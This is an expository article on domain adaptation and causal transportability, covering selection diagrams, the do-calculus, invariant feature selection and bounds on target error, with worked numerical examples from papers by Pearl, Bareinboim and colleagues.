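# How much causal knowledge domain adaptation needs: full causal models and partial information

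## Domain adaptation, causal models and what can be left unspecified

In machine learning, domain adaptation is the problem of making a predictor trained in one setting work in another. For example, a hospital trains a diagnostic model on ten years of its own records, and a second hospital with different patients and equipment wants to use it. The source domain is the setting where training data are plentiful, and the target domain is the setting where the predictor has to work. Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution over the features X, which the predictor takes as input, and the label Y, which it must predict. P denotes the source distribution and P* the target distribution. The classical guarantees of learning theory assume that P and P* are equal, but in domain adaptation they differ.

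These problems differ in what target data the learner has. In domain generalization it has none. In unsupervised adaptation it has unlabelled target data, such as the second hospital's patient records without the diagnoses. In supervised adaptation it also has some target labels, usually few. Usage varies, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, reserve the term "domain adaptation" for the case with labels. They point out that a learner with labelled target data can always ignore the source data and train on the target alone, so the open question is how fast it can learn, whereas a learner without target labels may be unable to learn at all.

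### Why source data are not enough

Let X be a fair coin, 0 or 1, in every domain, and compare two problems:

- Source: Y = X. Target: Y = X.
- Source: Y = X. Target: Y = 1 − X.

A learner that sees only the source receives the same data in both problems and must return the same predictor. Any predictor's errors on the two targets add up to 1, so it does no better than guessing in at least one of the problems. More source data would not help. Unlabelled target data would not help either, because the coin is fair in both targets.

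Ruling out the second target is an assumption, though one most people would make because the target looks perverse. The usual assumption is covariate shift, under which the distribution of the features may change but P(Y | X) does not. This is not enough when the target contains inputs the source never produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof using two labelling rules that agree wherever the source has data and are opposite elsewhere. Any algorithm that uses only source data must be wrong on the new inputs for at least one of the rules.

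Adaptation can fail even when the two domains look alike, as Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one of their examples, retold in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the source inputs sit at the odd multiples of a small number ξ and all carry the label 0, while the target inputs sit at the even multiples and all carry the label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially. The available predictors are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The domains are only ξ apart by the distance measure that the standard error bounds use. Each domain has a threshold that classifies it perfectly, but the one that is best for the source misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the target.

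Their general result is that a learner without target labels needs both similar inputs across the two domains and some predictor that does well in both. Assuming covariate shift does not replace either condition. The second condition is hard to check because doing so usually requires the target labels that the learner lacks. Ben David and colleagues also studied reweighting, a popular method that gives source examples more weight where the target has more inputs. They found pairs of tasks that look identical in the training inputs, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other.

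Forcing the domains to look alike can itself do damage. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both domains. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both sets of inputs uniform between 0 and 1, which is the perfect alignment that many neural adaptation methods aim for. But the source now has label 1 in the upper half and the target has it in the lower half, so the source and target errors of any predictor on the shifted inputs add up to 1, and fitting the source better makes the predictor worse on the target.

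All of these conditions concern distributions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) argues that such regularities follow from something more basic, that the processes generating the data are partly the same in both domains. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) observes that if an outside influence changes the features, assuming covariate shift amounts to treating the features as causes of the label. Causal models let us state such assumptions explicitly.

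### A causal model and its graph

A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts: a set of variables, a noise term for each, a function that sets each variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a medical case with a risk factor R (smoking, say), a disease Y and a symptom C (a cough):

```
R := f_R(N_R)
Y := f_Y(R, N_Y)
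C := f_C(Y, N_C)
```

The sign := marks an assignment, so the disease gets its value from the risk factor. Solving the second line for R would not justify the claim that disease causes smoking.

The functions are unspecified as written, but the same researchers chose specific ones for their simulations. R is a constant plus standard normal noise, and the constant changes sign between source and target. Y equals 1 with probability σ(R − m), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. C is normal with variance 1 and a mean that depends on Y. If m = 0 and the mean of C is 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, a patient with R = 0 has an even chance of disease before anyone measures the cough. A cough score of C = 1 is about 7.4 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so it raises the probability of disease to 0.88. This calculation doesn't use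 the constant in R, so the answer is the same in both domains.

The causal graph, R → Y → C, records only which variable directly affects which, leaving out the functions and the noise distribution. Its missing arrows are still substantial claims. The absence of an arrow from R to C means that smoking causes coughs only through the disease. This may be false, since smokers without the disease may cough too.

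A mechanism is the function and noise distribution that produce one variable from its direct causes. When the noise terms are independent of one another, each mechanism determines the conditional distribution of its variable given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of these conditionals: P(R) P(Y | R) P(C | Y). This factorization is useful because a change of domain often changes only some of the factors. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with the altitudes and temperatures of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should carry over. If the joint distribution is instead factorized into the distribution of temperature and that of altitude given temperature,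 neither factor carries over.

A confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences two or more of the measured ones. In an SCM it appears as dependence between noise terms, and in the graph as a double-headed arrow. Confounders matter for prediction because they create features that work well until the domain changes. Jalaldoust and colleagues built a case with two source domains. The label is the parity of ten binary causes, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A feature W copies the hidden factor almost exactly in the sources but is pure noise in the target. Another feature, Z, equals the label nine times in ten and otherwise equals W. They compared the errors of three classifiers:

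| Features the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that does best on both sources performs close to chance in the target. The one that uses only the causes is safe but mediocre, and the one that does best in the target relies on an effect of the label. So "use the causes" is too crude a rule, and ranking the three classifiers by source error gives the wrong order. Z and W differ in that only Z's mechanism stays the same.

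Reading such consequences off a graph requires a test called d-separation. A path is any sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if two of the path's arrows point into it. A set of observed variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider between the path's ends, or if the path has a collider and neither that collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are then independent given the set, whatever the functions are.

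In the medical graph, observing the diagnosis Y blocks the path R → Y → C, so smoking gives no further information about the cough. Suppose a genetic predisposition G also causes the disease, which adds the path G → Y ← R. When nothing is observed, the collider Y blocks this path, and genes and smoking are independent. Observing Y opens it. Among people with the disease, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to carry the gene, because something other than smoking must have caused their illness. Observing only the cough also opens the path, because the cough is an effect of Y. An open path allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it, since a direct and an indirect effect can happen to cancel. If we add a node that marks where two domains differ, checking for blocked paths from that node identifies features whose relation to the label carries over from one domain to the other.

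### What the theory asks for

Transportability theory, begun by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, concerns when a result from one domain can be computed for another using causal assumptions. Its definitions begin with a pair of SCMs, but applying it does not require a complete SCM of both domains. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, distinguish fully specified models from partly specified ones. A fully specified model fixes the functions and the noise distribution, so it entails exactly one distribution over the observed variables. A partly specified model, usually a diagram, entails the set of all distributions that some choice of functions and noise could generate.

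The analyst supplies only the second kind. The SCMs in the definitions stand for whatever nature is doing, and a quantity counts as transportable if the available data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram. An answer that holds for every choice of functions cannot depend on knowing them. In the medical example, someone who knows the functions can calculate the figure of 0.88. Someone who knows only the graph, and that R alone has a different mechanism in the target, cannot calculate it. That person can still conclude that P(Y | R, C) is the same in both domains and estimate it from source records. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) has a case where some relearning is necessary. The graph is X → Y → Z, only the process that sets Y has changed, and the task is to predict X from Z. It is enough to relearn P*(y | x) in the new environment and combine it with the old pieces:

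P*(x, y, z) = P(x) P*(y | x) P(z | y)

Nobody has to measure Z there, or write down a function.

Some questions do require knowing the functions. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen take the model Y := 3X + noise and a single case with X = 2 and Y = 6.5. To work out what Y would have been in that case had X been 1, we need the equation, which shows that the noise was 0.5 and so Y would have been 3.5. Prediction in a new domain seldom requires this much information.

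It does require knowledge that a graph of one domain lacks, namely the shift set, which contains the variables whose mechanisms may differ between source and target. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this knowledge is more demanding than the knowledge needed to draw either graph alone. Leaving a variable out of the shift set assumes that its mechanism is identical in both domains. A cautious analyst can include every variable, but then the source data provide no information about the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) suggests that discovery algorithms might infer the diagrams from data where structural knowledge is missing, but this helps more with the arrows than with the shift set. As Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), source data alone,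 however plentiful, cannot establish that a relation between features and label will hold in the target.

The standard theory also assumes that both domains share one graph, but this assumption can fail. In an example from Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, the variables are digits. In the source domain, Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise, modulo 10, while in the target it is X₃ − X₂ plus the same kind of noise, modulo 10. No subset of the features has the same relation to Y in both domains. But both domains use the same mechanism, noisy subtraction, so a learner that knows which digits are the inputs in each domain can learn the mechanism from source data and apply it in the target without any target examples.

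### Levels of causal knowledge

Methods for adaptation can be arranged by how much of all this they require.

| Level | What must be known |
|---|---|
| Full SCM | The direct causes of every variable, the functions and the noise distribution, for the target as well as the source |
| Graph plus shift set | The arrows, including those for hidden confounders, and which mechanisms may differ |
| Incomplete graph | A range of possible graphs, or of possible shift sets, that includes the true one |
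| Invariances found in data | That a relation which is stable across several source domains will also hold in the target |
| Causal direction alone | Whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features |
| None | Nothing about causes |

The methods are ordered roughly from most to least causal knowledge required. Finding invariances requires no causal graph, but it requires several source domains that differ from one another, which a hospital with a single archive does not have. Methods that start from causal direction usually also assume which of the two mechanisms has changed.

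The middle levels of causal knowledge often leave a few candidate predictors, where full knowledge would leave one. Kostin and colleagues describe a skin cancer predictor with a known graph, two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The source and target populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. Nobody knows whether it also affects the other group. If it does, the safe predictor uses only the causes. If it doesn't, adding the second group of symptoms is equally safe and could improve predictions. The graph and the source data aren't enough to determine which case holds, but a few labelled patients from the target population might be.

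## Predicting in a new domain with a known causal graph

An analyst who knows both the causal graph and the shift set can work out, before collecting any data, whether a target quantity is computable and which measurements it requires. There are five steps:

1. Draw the causal graph, including the double-headed arrows for hidden confounders.
2. Add a selection node, labelled S, that points at each variable in the shift set.
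3. Write down the target quantity of interest, known as the query.
4. Rewrite the query, using probability theory and a set of rules called the do-calculus, until it contains only quantities that the available data can supply.
5. Estimate those quantities and combine them.

### Selection diagrams and the do-calculus

A causal graph with selection nodes is called a selection diagram. One value of the selection nodes S gives the source domain and another, s*, gives the target domain, so P*(y) means the same as P(y | s*). *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which the two domains share both variables and arrows.

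Transportability theory began with experiments rather than prediction. A trial measures the effect of a treatment in one population, and researchers want to know the effect in another, where they can only observe. They want to find P*(y | do(x)), where the star marks the second population and do(x) is an intervention that sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. In an SCM, this means replacing the function for X with the constant x. P(y | do(x)) can differ from P(y | x), the distribution of Y among people with X = x. If sicker people are more likely to seek out a drug, those who take it may do worse than those who don't, even though the drug helps.

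Pearl and Bareinboim define transportability for this setting. Let P be the observational distribution of the source, I the collection of its experimental distributions, and P* the observational distribution of the target. The query is transportable if P, I and P* determine its value given the selection diagram, meaning that any two pairs of SCMs that fit the diagram and agree on P, I and P* also agree on the query.

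The do-calculus has three rules for disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W. Each rule applies if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete certain arrows from the graph.

- Rule 1 removes an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X.
- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
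- Rule 3 removes an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows into every member of Z that is not an ancestor of W.

The derivation starts from P(y | do(x), s*) and succeeds when s* appears only in terms that contain no do operator. A term without s* is the same in both domains, so researchers can estimate it from source data, using an experiment if necessary. They can estimate a term with s* but no do operator from the passive observations they have of the target.

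### Three stories and three formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the method with a Los Angeles trial that measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y at each level of a third variable Z. New York has a different distribution of Z, and the effect we should predict there depends on what Z is.

Suppose Z is age, which influences both who seeks treatment and how well they do. The cities differ only in their age distributions, so the selection node points at Z. The derivation takes three lines:

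```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*)
              = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)
```

In the second line, Rule 1 removes s* from the first factor, because age and treatment block every path from S to Y. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor, because treatment cannot change anyone's age. The resulting transport formula combines age-specific effects from the Los Angeles trial with the age distribution of New York.

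Suppose the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.10 in the young and by 0.40 in the old. If 20% of people in Los Angeles are old, the average effect there is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. If 60% of New Yorkers are old, their average effect is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28.

Demographers have reweighted rates in this way for more than a century. Causal theory adds the condition that justifies it, which Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissibility. X and Z together must block every path from the selection nodes to Y once we delete the arrows into X. The treatment must also not affect any variable in Z. Hidden confounding between treatment and outcome is not a problem here, because the trial randomized the treatment.

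Now let Z be proficiency in English. It affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is related to both through age, which nobody recorded. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger. The selection node again points at Z, but now the only route from S to the outcome is S → Z ← age → Y, and the collider Z blocks it. The correct formula involves no reweighting at all:

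P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Reweighting by proficiency would condition on the collider and open the path. For example, with the same age-specific effects as before, if 80% of the old and 30% of the young in Los Angeles are proficient, then 40% of the city is proficient, and the average effect is 0.22 among the proficient and 0.12 among the rest. If 60% of New Yorkers are proficient, reweighting gives 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.18, but the true effect in New York is 0.16, the same as in Los Angeles.

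The 60% figure could also arise if New Yorkers learn the language at the same ages as people in Los Angeles, but 60% of them are old. The true effect would then be 0.28. The proficiency figures are identical in both cases, so choosing between 0.16 and 0.28 requires knowing why the cities differ. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one.

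In the last story the treatment affects Z. Let X be a drug, Z cholesterol and Y freedom from heart disease, and let the drug work partly by lowering cholesterol. The two populations differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to the drug. Conditional on X and Z, the outcome is independent of S, provided that no hidden variable affects both cholesterol and heart disease. The trial can therefore supply P(y | do(x), z). The weights must now describe cholesterol among people who take the drug:

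P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

Suppose half of the treated patients in the trial reached low cholesterol, and 90% of those patients stayed healthy, against 60% of the other treated patients. The overall rate of staying healthy among treated patients was therefore 0.75. If 70% of people who take the drug in the new population have low cholesterol, the predicted rate for them is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.81. If only 40% of the whole population, including people who don't take the drug, had low cholesterol, weighting by that figure would mistakenly give 0.72.

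The last formula uses P*(z | x) estimated from passive observation, so it also requires that no hidden variable affects both drug use and cholesterol. If one does, the researchers need a second experiment, in the target, to measure the drug's effect on cholesterol. That experiment may still cost much less than one that runs until heart disease develops.

Larger diagrams give longer formulas, but the method is the same. Pearl and Bareinboim work through a diagram with five variables besides treatment and outcome and obtain

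P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

Two of these terms have to come from the trial, and the other two come from observing the target. The formula does not include the other two variables, U and V, so nobody needs to measure them in either population.

### From causal effects to prediction

A predictor needs P*(y | x), which involves no intervention. Under the definition above, the analyst has the target's whole observational distribution, including the labels, so this query would be trivial. In domain adaptation the target labels are usually missing. The same method still applies, but with fewer available quantities.

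*The Do-Calculus Revisited* considers the chain X → Y → Z, where only the mechanism of Y has changed and the task is to predict X from Z. A numerical example shows what the graph can save in this case. Let X be an infection, Y a fever and Z the alarm of a temperature scanner. Half of the patients at both the source and target hospitals have the infection. At the source hospital, 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever, and the scanner sounds for 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without. A patient who sets off the alarm there has the infection with probability 0.82. At the target hospital, many patients have already taken a fever-reducing drug, so only 60% of infected patients have a fever.

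The graph reduces the problem to relearning P*(y | x), the rate of fever among infected and uninfected patients. Combining the new rates with the old P(x) and P(z | y) gives 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.18) = 0.76 for the probability that an alarm means an infection. The target hospital could calculate this before installing a scanner. The method requires measuring fewer features, but it still needs some labelled data, because infection is the label and someone must find out which patients in a target sample are infected. Pearl argues that the saving in measurement can be large in complex problems, because with fewer variables, fewer samples are also enough for a given accuracy. The analyst can often choose which variables to leave out, and the sensible choice then depends on the cost of measuring each.

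Relearning a mechanism that involves the label is usually impossible without any target labels. The simplest alternative is to find features such that the label's distribution given them does not depend on S, and train on those features in the source domain.

### Selecting features from the graph

A set of features is invariant if it d-separates the label from every selection node. When there are no hidden confounders and the label's mechanism does not change, the best such set contains every feature except the children of the label whose mechanisms may shift and those children's descendants.

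The rule follows from the definition of a blocked path. If a cause V of the label shifts, conditioning on V blocks the path S → V → Y, so a predictor can safely use shifted causes. If V is instead an effect of the label, conditioning on V or anything downstream of it opens the path S → V ← Y. The predictor can still use a shifted grandchild of the label if it also uses the child between them and that child is unshifted, because conditioning on the child blocks the path.

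Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, defined the stable blanket, the smallest subset of the kept features that retains all their information about the label. It consists of the label's causes, its remaining children, and the other causes of those children. They proved that no other set of features that generalizes to new environments has a lower mean squared error. If nothing shifts, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to the label. If every feature shifts, it contains only the label's causes.

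A four-feature example, extended from a toy model in the same paper, shows what the rule is worth. The label Y is the severity of a disease, and every noise term N is standard normal:

```
X1 := N1              exposure
Y  := X1 + N_Y        severity
X2 := Y + c + N2      laboratory reading
X3 := Y + N3          symptom score
X4 := X2 + N4         triage grade, based on the laboratory reading
```

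The constant c is 0 in the source and 3 in the target, where the laboratory's machine reads too high. Only X2 is in the shift set. The rule drops X2, because it is a shifted child of Y, and X4, because it is a descendant of X2. The mean squared errors of the best linear predictors trained on the source are as follows:

| Features | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
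| X1, X3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X1, X3, X4 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| X1, X2, X3, X4 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Using only the cause X1 is safe but ignores the useful information in the symptom score. The triage grade carries the error of the laboratory reading, even though nurses assign the grade in the same way at both hospitals. If c were less than about 1.2 in the target, the predictor with all four features would be more accurate than the one with the stable set. The rule protects against shifts of any size but loses some accuracy when the shift is small.

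Hidden confounders complicate the rule. Suppose a single feature X causes Y and also shares a hidden cause with it, and the mechanism of X shifts. Leaving X out of the predictor leaves the path S → X → Y open. Including X opens the path S → X ↔ Y, on which X is a collider. Neither choice gives an invariant predictor, although the label's own mechanism is the same in both domains. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) therefore makes the stricter assumption that no shift acts on the label or on any variable joined to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. In the single-feature example, the causal effect P*(y | do(x)) still transports without adjustment, because randomizing X removes the influence of S.

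Confounding can also leave several invariant sets, none of which contains the others. Kostin and colleagues note that with d features there may be as many as 2^(d/4) such sets, even when the analyst knows the whole graph and the shift set. With 40 features, the analyst could face up to 1,024 candidate predictors and cannot rank them by accuracy from the graph alone.

A stable predictor can exist even when no useful set of features is invariant. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a model that diagnoses lung cancer T from chest pain C and aspirin use A. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, so the selection node S points at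 A. Conditioning on either aspirin or pain opens the path T ← smoking → A ← S. The only invariant set is therefore the empty one, which gives every patient the same risk.

Their solution is to predict as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by intervention:

P(t | c, do(a)) ∝ P(t) P(c | t, a)

Both terms on the right are the same in every hospital and can be estimated from the source data. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, 60% and 10% do. The predicted risk of cancer is then 0.31 for a patient who has chest pain and takes no aspirin, and 0.40 for one who has chest pain despite taking aspirin. The calculation deliberately ignores that people on aspirin are more often smokers, because the strength of that link depends on local prescribing habits.

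Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that this approach, which they call graph surgery, finds stable predictors in strictly more situations than feature selection does. It can also handle some shifts in the label's own mechanism. It does not recover P*(t | c, a), which would be the best predictor for a particular hospital. With enough hidden variables, the interventional distribution may also be impossible to compute from source data.

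### Completeness and the s-bow arc

Failing to derive a transport formula by hand doesn't show that none exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* gives an algorithm, sID, that decides whether one does. It breaks the query into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden confounders. For each factor, it checks whether the source value applies unchanged in the target and whether target observations alone determine the value. If every factor passes at least one of these tests, sID combines them into a transport formula. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure.

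The algorithm is sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct. It is also complete, meaning that when it fails, no formula exists. No other method, including a neural network with unlimited data, can then compute the query from the same kinds of data and the same assumptions. The do-calculus is complete in the same sense, so its three rules are enough to derive a formula for every transportable effect.

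Proving that a query is not transportable requires two models that fit the diagram and match on all the available data but give different answers to the query. The smallest diagram that allows this is the s-bow arc, in which X causes Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and a selection node points at Y.

Let U be a fair coin, and let X = U unless someone intervenes. Let D be 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are equal. In the source, both models set Y = D. In the target, Model 1 sets Y = 1 − D, and Model 2 sets Y = 1 whatever D is. The probabilities that Y = 1 are then:

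| Setting | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, passive observation | 0 | 0 |
| Source, experiment that sets X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, passive observation | 1 | 1 |
| Target, experiment that sets X to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three rows cover everything the researchers can observe, and the models are identical on all of them. They differ only in what happens in the target when X and U are unequal, which never occurs there without an intervention. The source experiment produces such cases, but its results don't apply to the target because the mechanism of Y has changed.

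Both features of the diagram are needed. If the selection node did not point at Y, the result of the source experiment would hold in the target. If there were no hidden variable, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), which can be estimated from target observations. Prediction without target labels has even stricter requirements. No method can guarantee correct predictions under the diagram X → Y ← S, even with no hidden variables, as in the coin example, where the target label could be X or 1 − X.

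The same pattern can block transport when it occurs around a cause of Y, even if no selection node points at Y itself. The general form of this obstacle, called an s-hedge, consists of two nested groups of variables. Hidden confounders connect the variables within each group, both groups contain a shifted mechanism, and only the larger group includes a treated variable. An effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for any part of it.

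Completeness is relative to the information the analyst supplies. For example, an experiment in the target domain would settle the s-bow arc case. Pearl and Bareinboim also point out that assumptions about the form of the functions, such as that a treatment never harms anyone or that effects add up, can make more queries transportable. A query without a unique answer may still have informative bounds.

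### Several sources, limited experiments and policies

The original theory assumes one source in which researchers can run any experiment they like. Later work relaxed both conditions. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl gives an example with two randomized studies of the effect of X on Y, where X works through an intermediate variable W. Neither study can determine the effect in the target by itself. But the mechanism of W in study i matches the target, and so does the mechanism of Y in study h, which gives

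P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P_h(y | w, do(x)) P_i(w | do(x))

Conventional meta-analysis would take a weighted average of the two studies' overall results, and that average could be wrong however large the studies were.

Later papers extended the completeness results by relaxing one restriction at a time. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2014) covers several source domains where only some experiments are possible in each. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for computing the target effect and proves that an existing algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) allows any mixture of observational and experimental datasets from different domains and shows that the do-calculus remains complete.

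Many real decisions change the mechanism that determines a variable X without setting X to the same value for everyone. For example, a hospital may adopt a policy of choosing the dose according to a patient's weight. Such changes are called soft interventions. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the graphical condition under which their effects are transportable, along with an algorithm and the σ-calculus, a version of the do-calculus that is complete for this task.

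Recent work applies selection diagrams to offline reinforcement learning and to network data. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses a single diagram for several sources, and the values of its selection nodes determine which domain's mechanism applies. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) deals with people connected in a network, where one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. Its diagrams have two selection nodes, one for differences in people's characteristics and one for differences in network structure.

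*Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) provides a more detailed test. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent repeatedly observes a context, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. In the paper's version, the true context Z is hidden and the agent sees only a proxy W. For instance, a self-driving car might have to use camera images to choose a driving policy for the current weather. The agent also has a dataset from another domain, which includes Z. The distribution of contexts differs between the domains, as it would between summer and winter, but the mechanisms that produce the proxy and the reward are the same.

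This is close to the story about language proficiency, with age as the hidden context, and the transport formula is

P*(y | w, do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | z, x) P*(z | w)

The source data supply the first term. The second is a problem, because nobody observes Z in the target. When Z and W are both binary, Deng and colleagues recover it from three frequencies of the proxy. Let q be the proportion of target cases with W = 1. Let a be the proportion of source cases with W = 1 among those where Z = 1, and b the same proportion among those where Z = 0. Then

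P*(z=1) = (q − b) / (a − b)

Bayes' theorem then gives P*(z | w). With the earlier figures, and assuming that the difference in proficiency comes entirely from age, the proportion of old people in New York is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. Among proficient New Yorkers the proportion is 0.8, so their average treatment effect is 0.34. Using the average effect of 0.22 for proficient people in Los Angeles would underestimate it by more than a third.

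In simulations by Deng and colleagues, agents that copied the source relation between proxy and reward kept losing reward at a steady rate. Agents that ignored the source data and learned from scratch did better in the long run, because their losses slowed as they learned. The copying agents thus showed negative transfer, meaning that they did worse with the source data than they would have without it. Agents that used the transport formula avoided this problem and learned faster than those that started from scratch. For complex proxies such as images, where the equation above has no simple counterpart, the researchers approximated the hidden context with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of its inputs.

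These tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data, so they show how well the formula works when its assumptions hold. The method also needs a proxy that carries information about the context. If W is equally common in both contexts, the denominator is zero. If the two frequencies are close, small errors in estimating them produce large errors in P*(z).

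## When the graph does not settle the answer

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease from a symptom and a laboratory test. The disease causes both, and 30% of patients have it. The symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the test gives the wrong result for 10% of patients in each group. A second hospital has the same kind of patients but a different laboratory, so only the test is in the shift set. Nobody has data from the second hospital yet.

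Two SCMs fit the graph and all the source data equally well. In one, the new laboratory's test is always right, and in the other it is always wrong. The error of a diagnostic rule at the second hospital therefore has a range of possible values:

| Diagnose the disease if | Error in the source | Lowest target error | Highest target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is positive | 10% | 0% | 100% |
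| The symptom is present and the test is positive | 9.1% | 6% | 37% |
| The symptom is present or the test is positive | 13.9% | 7% | 76% |
| The symptom is present | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The analyst can accept these ranges and choose the rule with the lowest worst-case error, which uses the symptom alone. Alternatively, the analyst can make a further assumption, for example that the new test is wrong for at most 20% of patients in each group. The rule that requires both signs then has an error of at most 12.2%, the lowest worst-case error of the four rules.

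### Bounding the error in the target

Jalaldoust and colleagues use the term partial transportability for the problem of bounding a target quantity that the diagram and the data do not determine. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe every SCM that fits the diagram with a finite list of probabilities.
2. Give each domain its own model, and require each source model to reproduce the data from its domain.
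3. Where two domains share a mechanism, require their models to share it too.
4. Among all the models that remain, find the one with the highest target error.

Minimising in the last step would give the lower end of the range, but Jalaldoust and colleagues compute only the upper end.

The first step is possible because discrete variables allow only finitely many functions. If X and Y are binary and X causes Y, in any single case Y follows one of four rules: it is 0 whatever X is, it is 1 whatever X is, it copies X, or it reverses X. Hidden influences, however complicated, can only select the rule and the value of X. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of a rule and a value of X, therefore cover every SCM with this graph, including those with a hidden confounder. Jalaldoust and colleagues proved that the resulting bound is tight, so no smaller bound is guaranteed to hold.

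One of their examples has this graph, a hidden confounder and two source domains. The target shares the mechanism of Y with source 1 and the mechanism of X with source 2, where X = 1 in 14% of cases. The classifier predicts the opposite of X, and it is wrong in about 10% of cases in source 1 and 5% in source 2. If the target simply combines the two shared mechanisms as the example defines them, the error there is also about 10%. But the following model fits everything that is known just as well:

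| Rule for Y | Share of cases | X in source 1 | X in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 72.25% | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 14% | 0 | 1 |
| Copies X | 9.5% | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 |
| Reverses X | 4.25% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is wrong whenever Y equals X. In source 1 this happens only in the third row, but in the target it happens in the first three rows, which make up about 96% of cases. The shared mechanisms determine how common each rule is and how often X is 1, but not which rules occur with which values of X, because the confounder links the two. Solving the optimisation problem by hand shows that the classifier's error in the target could be anywhere from 0% to 96%, so its worst-case error is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

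The list of probabilities becomes too long when there are many variables, and it cannot describe images. For these cases, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism with a neural network, using the same weights in all domains that share the mechanism. The Neural-TR algorithm first estimates the transportable parts of the target distribution and holds them fixed. It then adjusts only the remaining networks, searching among the targets consistent with the source data for the one with the highest error.

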